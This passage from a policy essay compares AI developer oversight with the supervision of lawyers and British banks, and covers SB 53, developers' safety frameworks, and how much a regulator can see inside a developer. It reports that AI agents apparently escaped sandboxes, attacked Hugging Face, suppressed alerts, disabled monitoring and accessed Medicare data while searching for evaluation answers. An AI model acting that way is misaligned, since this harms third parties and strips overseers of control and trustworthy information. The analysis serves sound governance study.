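The costs also differ, since answering clients promptly is cheap and good for business, while strict isolation can cost a developer more than it saves, as in the invented sandbox example. Self-assessment might well lead developers to make cheap improvements they had overlooked, such as deciding in advance who can stop a test. But the Australian evidence gives no reason to expect it to lead to expensive improvements that mostly protect other people.

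Some features of the scheme would transfer more easily. A law could require a named director to answer for a developer's safety systems, and a supervisor could discuss each self-assessment with that person, as Nova Scotia's staff do with lawyers. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the supervisor could also inspect all of them and would not need to rely on their ratings to choose which to inspect.

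Mark says his office also encouraged law firms listed on the stock exchange to state in their founding documents that their first duty was to the court, then to the client, and only then to shareholders. Two firms did so. An AI company's founding documents could rank public safety above shareholders' interests, but its directors would have no licence to lose if they ignored that ranking.

### Licensing the engineers

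*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes filling that gap by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Legislation would forbid building AI without a licence. A body of AI engineers would decide who needs one, set the requirements for getting and keeping it, and write mandatory codes of conduct and technical guidelines. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke them. A professional board could then fine the engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. People harmed by an engineer's failure to meet professional standards could also sue for malpractice.

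The main attraction of licensing engineers is that they could refuse an unsafe instruction by citing a professional duty, as lawyers can, and warn that following it would expose the company to liability. Sharma compares this to a hospital, where managers may want to cut costs but can't make doctors commit malpractice to do it. Licensing could also help competition, because qualified engineers could leave a large developer and take their credentials to a new company.

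One objection is that AI has no settled standards for a licensing body to enforce. Sharma replies that professions usually begin with crude minimum standards against the worst practices and refine them over time. A licensing body could already expect engineers to understand the statistics behind their models, test for bias, and use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. These standards would be a reasonable start, but they don't settle how strictly to isolate a model that can break into computers. The licensing body would face the same uncertainty as a government regulator, though its members would probably understand it better.

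The malpractice standard could also be too lenient. Sharma would judge engineers by the customary practice of their profession, as courts judge doctors, because outcomes in AI are so unpredictable. That protects a careful engineer from blame for bad luck. But if every developer used loose sandboxes, an engineer who did the same could cite custom in her defence. The profession would have to set standards above common practice, even though most of its members would work for the companies that had to pay to meet them.

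Licensing individuals would also bring back the problem that led Schneyer to look to Australia. A disciplinary board that waits for complaints acts only after the fact, and it may punish one engineer for a decision that came from the company's deadlines, budget and chain of command. Sharma answers that building AI starts with engineers, since company boards and executives lack the technical knowledge to judge what is feasible. But those boards and executives still decide how much time and money a safety test gets.

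New South Wales addressed this by giving an individual a duty to manage the whole firm and putting that person's licence at risk if they failed. For AI, that would mean licensing the director responsible for a developer's safety systems, whether or not every engineer also needed a licence. The director would need the authority to stop a test, or she could lose her licence over someone else's decision.

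## What happened when banks were regulated by principles

Large banks resemble frontier AI developers more closely than law firms do. There are few of them, they know more about their own risks than any supervisor, and outsiders suffer when they fail. The National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) notes that one major bank's failure can cut people off from their savings and destabilise other parts of the financial system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain relied heavily on broad principles to regulate its banks. The official accounts of what went wrong are stronger evidence against the supervision than against the principles.

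### How the Financial Services Authority worked

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the single regulator for British financial firms. It had many detailed rules, but it also held every firm to eleven broad principles. For example, a firm had to keep adequate financial resources and have adequate systems for managing risk. Firms largely worked out for themselves what counted as adequate, and the FSA could question their judgment.

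Adair Turner became the FSA's chairman during the crisis, and described its earlier thinking in the Financial Services Authority's *Turner Review* (2009). The FSA had believed that markets generally correct themselves, and that a bank's managers could judge its risks better than officials could. As long as the bank had proper procedures and skilled people, the FSA trusted its managers to strike the right balance between risk and profit. Its supervisors therefore tended to:

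- examine a bank's procedures and reporting lines, but seldom challenge its business strategy;
- check that candidates for senior risk jobs had an honest record, but leave the bank to judge their technical skill;
- look at banks one at a time, and pay too little attention to risks that were building up across all of them.

The FSA was also introducing Basel II, an international standard that let a large bank use its own risk models to help calculate how much capital it needed to absorb losses. This work occupied many of the most skilled people at the FSA and the banks. Turner later concluded that it had left too little attention for liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when it has to pay.

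Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for AI, but with close oversight, which one British bank in particular did not get.

### Three supervisors for Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, grew quickly by borrowing from investors and selling them bonds backed by its mortgages. It relied much less than other banks on savers' deposits. When investors stopped lending in August 2007, it could not replace their money. It asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan, the news leaked, and savers queued to withdraw their deposits. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* describes this as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The government guaranteed the deposits and, in February 2008, nationalised the bank.

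The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed how it had supervised the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports what they found:

- Supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank, none of them in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five of the eight took place on a single day. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each in the 2007 part of the period alone.
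- Northern Rock was the only bank or insurer in the FSA's "high impact" group without a programme for reducing its risks.
- Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn. Until February 2007, the teams in charge dealt mainly with insurers.
- Supervisors didn't have to give the FSA's risk panels any developed financial analysis, so the panels could not see how unusual the bank's funding was.

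In early 2006, one of those panels had lengthened the gap between the bank's main reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, later told MPs that three years was inadequate. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that he also said only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on the bank, although other teams visited regularly.

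### Principles, supervision or incentives

The principles gave the FSA grounds to act, since a bank that can't survive a few weeks without new loans arguably lacks adequate resources. One MP asked Sants why the FSA had done nothing if it had known for two years that the bank's reliance on borrowing was "extreme". Sants replied that nobody could have foreseen the combination of events that followed.

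A precise limit on that kind of borrowing would have been harder to overlook, and Turner later proposed discussing one. But somebody would have had to think of it before the crisis, and the precise rules that did exist also failed. The Basel standards required far too little capital against the assets that banks traded, and some banks moved business into separate legal entities to escape the capital rules. The crisis therefore doesn't show that detailed rules would have worked better.

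The failure of supervision is much clearer. The Treasury Committee found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty", though it called the bank's directors the "principal authors" of its difficulties. The FSA answered that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. The FSA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Turner's comparison of four countries gives it some support.

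| Country | How it supervised banks | How its banks had fared by early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intensively: one agency alone kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and examiners read individual loan files | No better than Britain at preventing failures |
| Spain | Intensively, and in some ways with more rules | Less affected so far |
| Canada | More like Britain, with far fewer supervisors per bank than the US | Less affected so far |
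| Britain | With 10 to 20 staff per major bank after a planned increase, none permanently on site | Several failures and rescues |

Turner inferred that supervisory style did not explain which countries did well. He thought other causes were more likely, such as Spain's requirement that banks set money aside in good years and Canada's limit on how much banks could borrow relative to their capital. Both are fairly precise rules. But four countries in one crisis are weak evidence, and Spain had to rescue many of its savings banks a few years later. Turner also ran a regulator that critics accused of supervising too lightly, so it suited him to find that heavier supervision had done no better.

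Turner judged that bonuses had encouraged excessive risk but mattered considerably less than poor standards for capital, liquidity and accounting. Many managers of the banks that lost most had owned large stakes in them, and some had chosen to put their cash bonuses into the bank's shares. Turner suspected that dominant executives tend to believe in their own strategies, whatever their contracts reward. Trout found similar overconfidence in frontier AI, where it would make the threat of lawsuits a weaker deterrent.

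Supervisors largely made the same mistake as the bankers. In April 2006, the International Monetary Fund wrote that banks had become more resilient by spreading their credit risk among more investors, and most experts agreed. Turner considered the failure to examine the system as a whole far more important than any lapse in supervising a single firm. More meetings at Northern Rock would have achieved little if the officials attending had accepted the directors' assumptions.

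### Closer supervision and named managers

The FSA's board confirmed its continued support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" when it published the audit in March 2008, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. A year later, Professional Adviser's *FSA signals move away from principles approach* described the Turner Review as a turn towards rules. The review did call for stricter standards on capital and liquidity, but many of its changes were to supervision.

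The FSA hired 280 more staff and committed to reviewing the most important banks at least every two years. It would now question a bank's strategy as well as its procedures, and test whether candidates for senior jobs were competent as well as honest. If a strategy looked too risky, the FSA would be more willing to make the bank hold more capital. It also planned to compare banks more closely. While working on the rescues, its staff had found that banks put noticeably different values on similar assets.

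In 2013, the government replaced the FSA with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. Both apply the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which started in 2016 for banks and in 2019 for most other financial firms. It works roughly as follows:

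1. A firm needs the regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role.
2. A written statement records what that manager answers for. In larger firms, a map shows how the managers' responsibilities fit together.
3. The firm itself certifies that staff in certain other important roles are fit for them.
4. If the firm breaks a requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

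The regime's effect is hard to measure. According to *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026), it has a reputation for raising standards of governance and conduct. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR* (2026) reports that the industry finds it broadly effective but needlessly burdensome in places. The industry's view is some evidence, because firms that bear the cost have little reason to exaggerate the benefit, but a bank is also unlikely to tell its regulator that accountability made no difference. Banks also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules over the same years, so even a clear improvement in their conduct would not prove that naming managers had caused it.

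The current reforms would make the regime cheaper and leave named responsibility in place. The first changes, described in CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026), took effect between April and September 2026 and include lighter requirements for criminal record checks and responsibility statements. The government also wants regulators to decide on new senior managers within two months instead of three. This will probably affect few appointments, since the FCA already decides 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA 98% (FCA, 2026). A second set of reforms needs new legislation.

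### Lawyers, accountants and dirty money

Britain's rules against money laundering rely on tens of thousands of professional firms to assess their own risks. Lawyers, accountants and company formation agents must work out how criminals might use their services, and check their clients accordingly. *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026), from the security think tank RUSI, gives the example of a sanctioned oligarch who sells a London townhouse through an offshore company. An agent registers the company, a solicitor transfers the house and an accountant keeps the books. Any of them could question the client or refuse the work.

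Twenty-two professional bodies supervise most of these firms, and the tax authority supervises the rest. Since 2018, the FCA's Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) has supervised the professional bodies. Thomas proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with an industry body answering to a public agency, but official findings on the existing arrangement are discouraging.

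In its fifth report, OPBAS found that none of the bodies it assessed was fully effective in all areas, and that the number and value of their fines had fallen, according to the FCA's *OPBAS finds improvements needed amongst anti-money laundering supervisors*. According to the FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve*, the latest report, OPBAS (2026), found that the bodies were more effective than at any time since 2018, but that their enforcement was still too weak to deter poor practice.

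OPBAS suspects the problem is partly that some of the bodies also represent the firms they supervise. OPBAS has also been slow to punish the bodies. It took its first enforcement action against one in 2025, seven years after it began work, according to GRC Report's *OPBAS Reports Stronger AML Oversight but Questions Whether Enforcement Goes Far Enough*. These findings are about how the bodies supervise, not how much dirty money got through, which nobody can count directly.

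Self-assessment has also disappointed the FCA. In March 2024, it wrote to the heads of about 1,200 lenders, safe-deposit providers and similar firms that it supervises only for money laundering. It listed common weaknesses and gave the firms six months to check themselves against the list. When it requested information from 300 of them in late 2025, it found further problems, according to Mondaq's *Annex 1 Firms Under The Regulatory Spotlight*. The firms may have improved after the letter, but the FCA had no earlier measurement for comparison. It learned about the remaining problems only by asking for evidence.

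In October 2025, the government decided to make the FCA the only money-laundering supervisor for lawyers, accountants and formation agents. Legal Futures' *FCA to take over anti-money laundering supervision of all lawyers* reports that many in the legal sector would have preferred to keep the professional bodies and give OPBAS more power. The bill to make this change has passed the House of Lords, and MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *FCA AML Supervision Reform*, the move should affect about 60,000 businesses, start in late 2028 and finish around 2030, after which OPBAS would close.

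Firms worry about paying two regulators and facing two investigations into the same mistake. Binns (2026), in *Square Pegs, Round Holes*, adds that the FCA is used to banks, which produce plenty of data, whereas solicitors' work is varied and the evidence about it is harder to quantify. RUSI supports moving firms to the new supervisor but warns that the move won't by itself improve supervision.

### What an AI supervisor would need

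An AI regulator could repeat the FSA's mistake with Northern Rock by having frontier developers supervised by a team that mainly handles data protection, or by changing the team every year. Its staff would also need to examine a company's overall risks as well as its individual records, because the American examiners who read individual loan files still missed the larger danger. Examiners at an AI company might similarly confirm that every test had a signed containment plan, but never ask whether the company should be running so many agents at once.

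The regulator would need enough access to compare developers in detail. If it could read several companies' containment plans and test logs, it might notice that one company allowed a connection the others blocked. But comparing companies only reveals where one differs from the rest, and the worst mistake before 2008 was one that nearly everybody made. Turner suggested inviting outside academics to argue against the conventional view, and a regulator that recruited mostly from AI developers would need them even more.

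Personal accountability would be easier to copy. A law could require each developer to name the managers responsible for containing unreleased models, monitoring them and limiting staff use of them, and to map those managers' duties so that none went unassigned. This may suit a large company better than the single responsible director in New South Wales. It would work best against neglect, since a manager who sincerely but mistakenly trusted her sandbox could argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

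Willingness to act before a loss is the hardest of these to secure. Northern Rock looked like a success for years. An official who had forced it to grow more slowly would have annoyed its shareholders and could never have proved that she had prevented a collapse. An official who halted a promising training run would be in the same position, and might also be blamed for helping foreign competitors.

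Bank supervisors can raise the capital a bank must hold, by a little or a lot, without going as far as closing it. An AI regulator would need similarly adjustable measures. It might limit how many agents a developer could run at once, or require a stricter sandbox until the developer had answered its questions. Officials would probably use such powers much sooner than they would order a shutdown.

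## Whether AI developers keep the safety rules they write

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, each large AI developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. New York and the European Union also rely on frameworks that developers write. California's officials have no power to tell a developer that its framework is inadequate, although the FSA could have told Northern Rock this about its funding and didn't. The record so far suggests that these frameworks influence companies, but that companies can reinterpret or rewrite a rule that becomes hard to keep.

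### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes later stages of training, so the law would catch some of the reasoning models that Ball thought fixed thresholds would miss. Only a company whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year has to write a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

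- drawing on national and international standards and on the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards in response to those tests;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
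- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law sets no minimum for any of these. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could probably comply by explaining that it seldom uses them. It must also address models that evade oversight inside the company, but can decide how strict a sandbox should be.

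A company must comply with its published framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report certain incidents.

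The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators softened the bill by adding that exception and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million.

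The maximum fine is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the invented sandbox example, the developer has a one-in-five chance of being caught and would keep its promise of strict isolation only if it faced more than 25 maximum fines. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

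SB 53 doesn't let any official approve or reject a framework. The attorney general could sue over a framework that omitted a required topic, or over a broken promise. But a company may set its danger threshold far too high, or its containment standard far too low, as long as it publishes and follows them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, on how little the law requires. He says a company adopts a plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it.

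### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, describes the main provisions.

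| | **California's SB 53** | **New York's RAISE Act** | **Safety chapter of the EU code** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Companies | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
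| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and certain other crimes, models evading control | Similar to California | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Framework and security | The developer describes its approach and sets its own standards | More detailed frameworks than in California | Security must at least guard against non-state attackers, insiders and models that try to copy themselves out |
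| Outside testing | The developer describes its approach | Similar to California | Independent evaluators test each new model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code comes closest to setting a minimum standard. A signatory's security goal must cover threats from its own staff, and the company must give outside evaluators adequate access, for which the code recommends at least 20 business days before release. It must also keep its risk managers independent and let staff challenge decisions about risk. Many of these duties depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", as a broad principle would, but in Europe a public authority can dispute the company's interpretation of them.

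Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on whistleblowers and the internal reporting of risks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

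Parts of the policy worked. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. The filters exist, but only Anthropic can know whether it would have built them without the policy.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge. Version 3.0 separates the measures that it plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. The company also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these are not "hard commitments". It gave several reasons for the change:

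- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
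- It might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. One security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to RAND, a research institute.

Anthropic adds that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping a promise is at least more honest than keeping it in name only, though SB 53 would also have allowed the easier definitions.

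Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also gives a competitive reason for dropping the pledge. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge before a less careful rival had forced it to choose, in anticipation of much the same problem that the two developers face in the invented example.

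The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But the earlier promise already had an exception, which Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. A footnote in version 2.1, from March 2025, said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or came close to passing, a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

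The newer policy commits Anthropic to following its stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under the earlier footnote, Anthropic's safeguards applied unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to relax them. Both approaches make one company's safety depend on another's, but the newer one requires somebody to verify what rivals are doing before the stricter commitments apply. If every developer adopted such a clause and none could verify what the others were doing, all of them might wait indefinitely.

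Other changes made Anthropic more open. It now publishes a report every three to six months on its models' risks, including gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. Since a policy change in April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews of those reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was the ninth version of the policy and the fifth that year. Some revision is reasonable, because in 2023 the models were mostly chatbots and couldn't run long tasks on a computer. But few outsiders can keep track of what a company has promised when it changes the document that often.

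### OpenAI's disputed thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its rule, whereas critics accuse OpenAI of ignoring one that was still in force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for hacking. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

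OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High hacking ability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the safety report released with the model had clarified the framework's "ambiguous" wording. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts found no such autonomy in the model, though the company admits it has no definitive way to measure it.

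The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly, but it published that reading alongside a product that the stricter reading would not yet have allowed it to release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them more clearly.

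The attack on Hugging Face in July reopened the argument over whether AI developers keep their own safety rules. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought the models behind the attack had reached OpenAI's Critical level. That level covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or one that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

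Johnston agreed with them on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The wording covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited would qualify. OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report after its review. OpenAI's earlier defence had also become harder to use, because the models had reportedly worked independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were now.

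In August, OpenAI reported that Astra might be Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place, which took "substantial engineering work". This is some of the best evidence that a developer's own framework can restrain it, since the policy prescribed a pause and OpenAI paused even though this delayed its own work. But by then its agents had publicly attacked another company, so OpenAI might have paused without any framework. It is also unclear whether pausing only some of the work was enough, because that depends on whether Astra counted as Critical at the time, which was for OpenAI to decide.

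### What outside reviews have found

Ayobami compared several frameworks in 2025 and found that they require safeguards at different points. Meta's requires safeguards only when a model has every ability that a particular attack would need, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it has only some of those abilities. One company could therefore hold back a model that another would release. Meta's definitions also depend on phrases such as "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable", which a company can interpret to suit itself.

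Ayobami also describes a broken promise that was easier to prove. Google had publicly committed to report its models' abilities and limitations, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe them. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. A similar omission today could therefore lead to a penalty, which is an improvement even if the law does not specify how good the assessments must be.

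The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, assesses nine leading companies in its AI Safety Index. By July 2026, the institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

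Anthropic's own documents support the institute's finding about Anthropic, though the institute is not a neutral source. The competition argument would explain why the four companies all weakened their safety rules. They may also have found, as Anthropic says it did, that their thresholds were too hard to measure.

An index like this is better at detecting weakened promises than broken ones. Anybody can compare two versions of a published policy, but checking whether staff followed the policy usually requires internal records. A company could score well for a strict framework that its engineers ignore, while another could lose marks for admitting that it can't keep a promise.

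### Why a vague promise is safer

If a developer loosens the sandbox in which it tests a model's hacking ability, the consequences under SB 53 depend heavily on what the developer wrote in its framework.

| What the framework promises | What the developer does | Does it break its promise? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to the internet during hacking tests | Adds a connection and leaves the framework alone | Yes | Perhaps nothing, unless somebody investigates or speaks out |
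| No connection to the internet during hacking tests | Changes the framework, then adds a connection | No | The new rule and the reason for it, within 30 days |
| "Appropriate" isolation during hacking tests | Adds a connection | Probably not | Perhaps nothing |

The developers in the table all have equally loose sandboxes, but only the first risks a fine. The second remains compliant while becoming less safe, and the third made a promise so vague that it never has to explain a change. Vigorous enforcement would give developers even more reason to make vague promises.

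Companies can also divide their promises between documents. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in February, but called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July. If the duty to comply covers only the legal document, a developer can put its most ambitious promises in another document, where the duty doesn't apply. The ban on misleading statements gives the public some protection because it covers anything a developer claims about managing catastrophic risk, but a company that sincerely made a promise and later dropped it may not have misled anyone.

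Defenders of SB 53 can reply that publication lets outsiders see when a developer backs away from a commitment. Anthropic had to explain in public why it was giving up its pledge, and critics could compare the explanation with the old text. If the pledge had been an internal memo, hardly anyone outside the company would have known it was abandoned. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published one that tied a danger level to particular safeguards.

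Publishing safety rules also gives the state something to enforce. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. A court may decide whether the promises were deceptive, which it couldn't do if OpenAI had made none. But if California wins, other developers' lawyers will probably look for promises to soften in their own frameworks.

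Publishing safety rules helps outsiders notice and criticise a developer that weakens them, but there is little sign that it prevents the weakening. Anthropic expected some criticism when it weakened its rules and went ahead, and the Future of Life Institute found that three other companies had also weakened theirs. Each visible change may even make the next one easier, because companies can point to what the others have done.

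A legislature could reduce the problem without writing a full set of standards. It could require a developer to announce any weakening of its framework 30 days before the change takes effect, and to finish, under the old rule, any tests it has already started. Critics and officials would have time to object, though the developer could still go ahead. Stopping a determined company would require a minimum standard, like the baseline that California's governor has proposed, or a supervisor who can reject a weak framework.

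Ayobami proposes that the government define the danger levels and what a developer must do at each one, basing the proposal on bank stress tests. Before the 2008 crisis, banks designed their own scenarios to test whether they could survive a downturn. After a reform in 2010, the Federal Reserve gave American banks standard scenarios, from ordinary conditions to a severe downturn, but still let them use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could specify an escape test, such as giving an AI model access to a single internal service and asking it to reach the internet, and let each developer decide how to run it. The results would be easier to compare, and no developer could pass by choosing an easier test.

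Anthropic now argues for something similar. It writes in its policy that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

Shared danger levels could still become outdated or leave something out, so Ayobami would define each one with examples of what a model can do and include any other task of equal complexity or consequence for safety. Deciding which tasks were equal would bring back some of the vagueness, but the company that wanted to release the model would no longer make the final judgement.

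## What a regulator can know about a developer's internal safety

A supervisor has to know what a developer's precautions are before it can reject weak ones, and a court can punish a broken promise only if somebody discovers it. Regulators of lawyers could rely on clients to complain, but an AI regulator has far less information, because the riskiest work happens on the developer's own computers and may leave no trace elsewhere.

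### What only the developer sees

Without the developer's help, officials usually can't see:

- unreleased models, including research models that the company never intends to sell;
- near misses, such as a model that gets out of its sandbox but does no damage before someone stops it;
- how staff use models inside the company, and which safeguards they have switched off;
- monitoring logs, which record what a model did and how quickly anyone reacted;
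- the company's reasons for accepting a risk, which may exist only in messages and meeting notes.

The developer's own view can also be incomplete, so its logs may be missing the events a regulator most needs to see. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company has admitted it wasn't monitoring the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The Associated Press reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

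### California's count of undisclosed incidents

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the same two figures. If these figures are right, OpenAI had publicly reported at most about a third of the incidents. NPR reports that the total is also higher than the number outside researchers had found on their own.

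No court has tested these figures, and they don't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing more cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

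The gap between the figures suggests that the state might have learned very little if nobody had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. It doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because California's law covers very few incidents of this kind. The attorney general announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he's right, the state got a total but not the details it needed to judge which incidents were serious.

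### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the Australian government at a publicly available address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed any personal health records.

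Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI says that for more than six of those weeks it didn't know what its model had done. It then waited at least ten days, and perhaps nearly six weeks, before telling anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident can shorten only the second delay, and shortening the first requires better monitoring.

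OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

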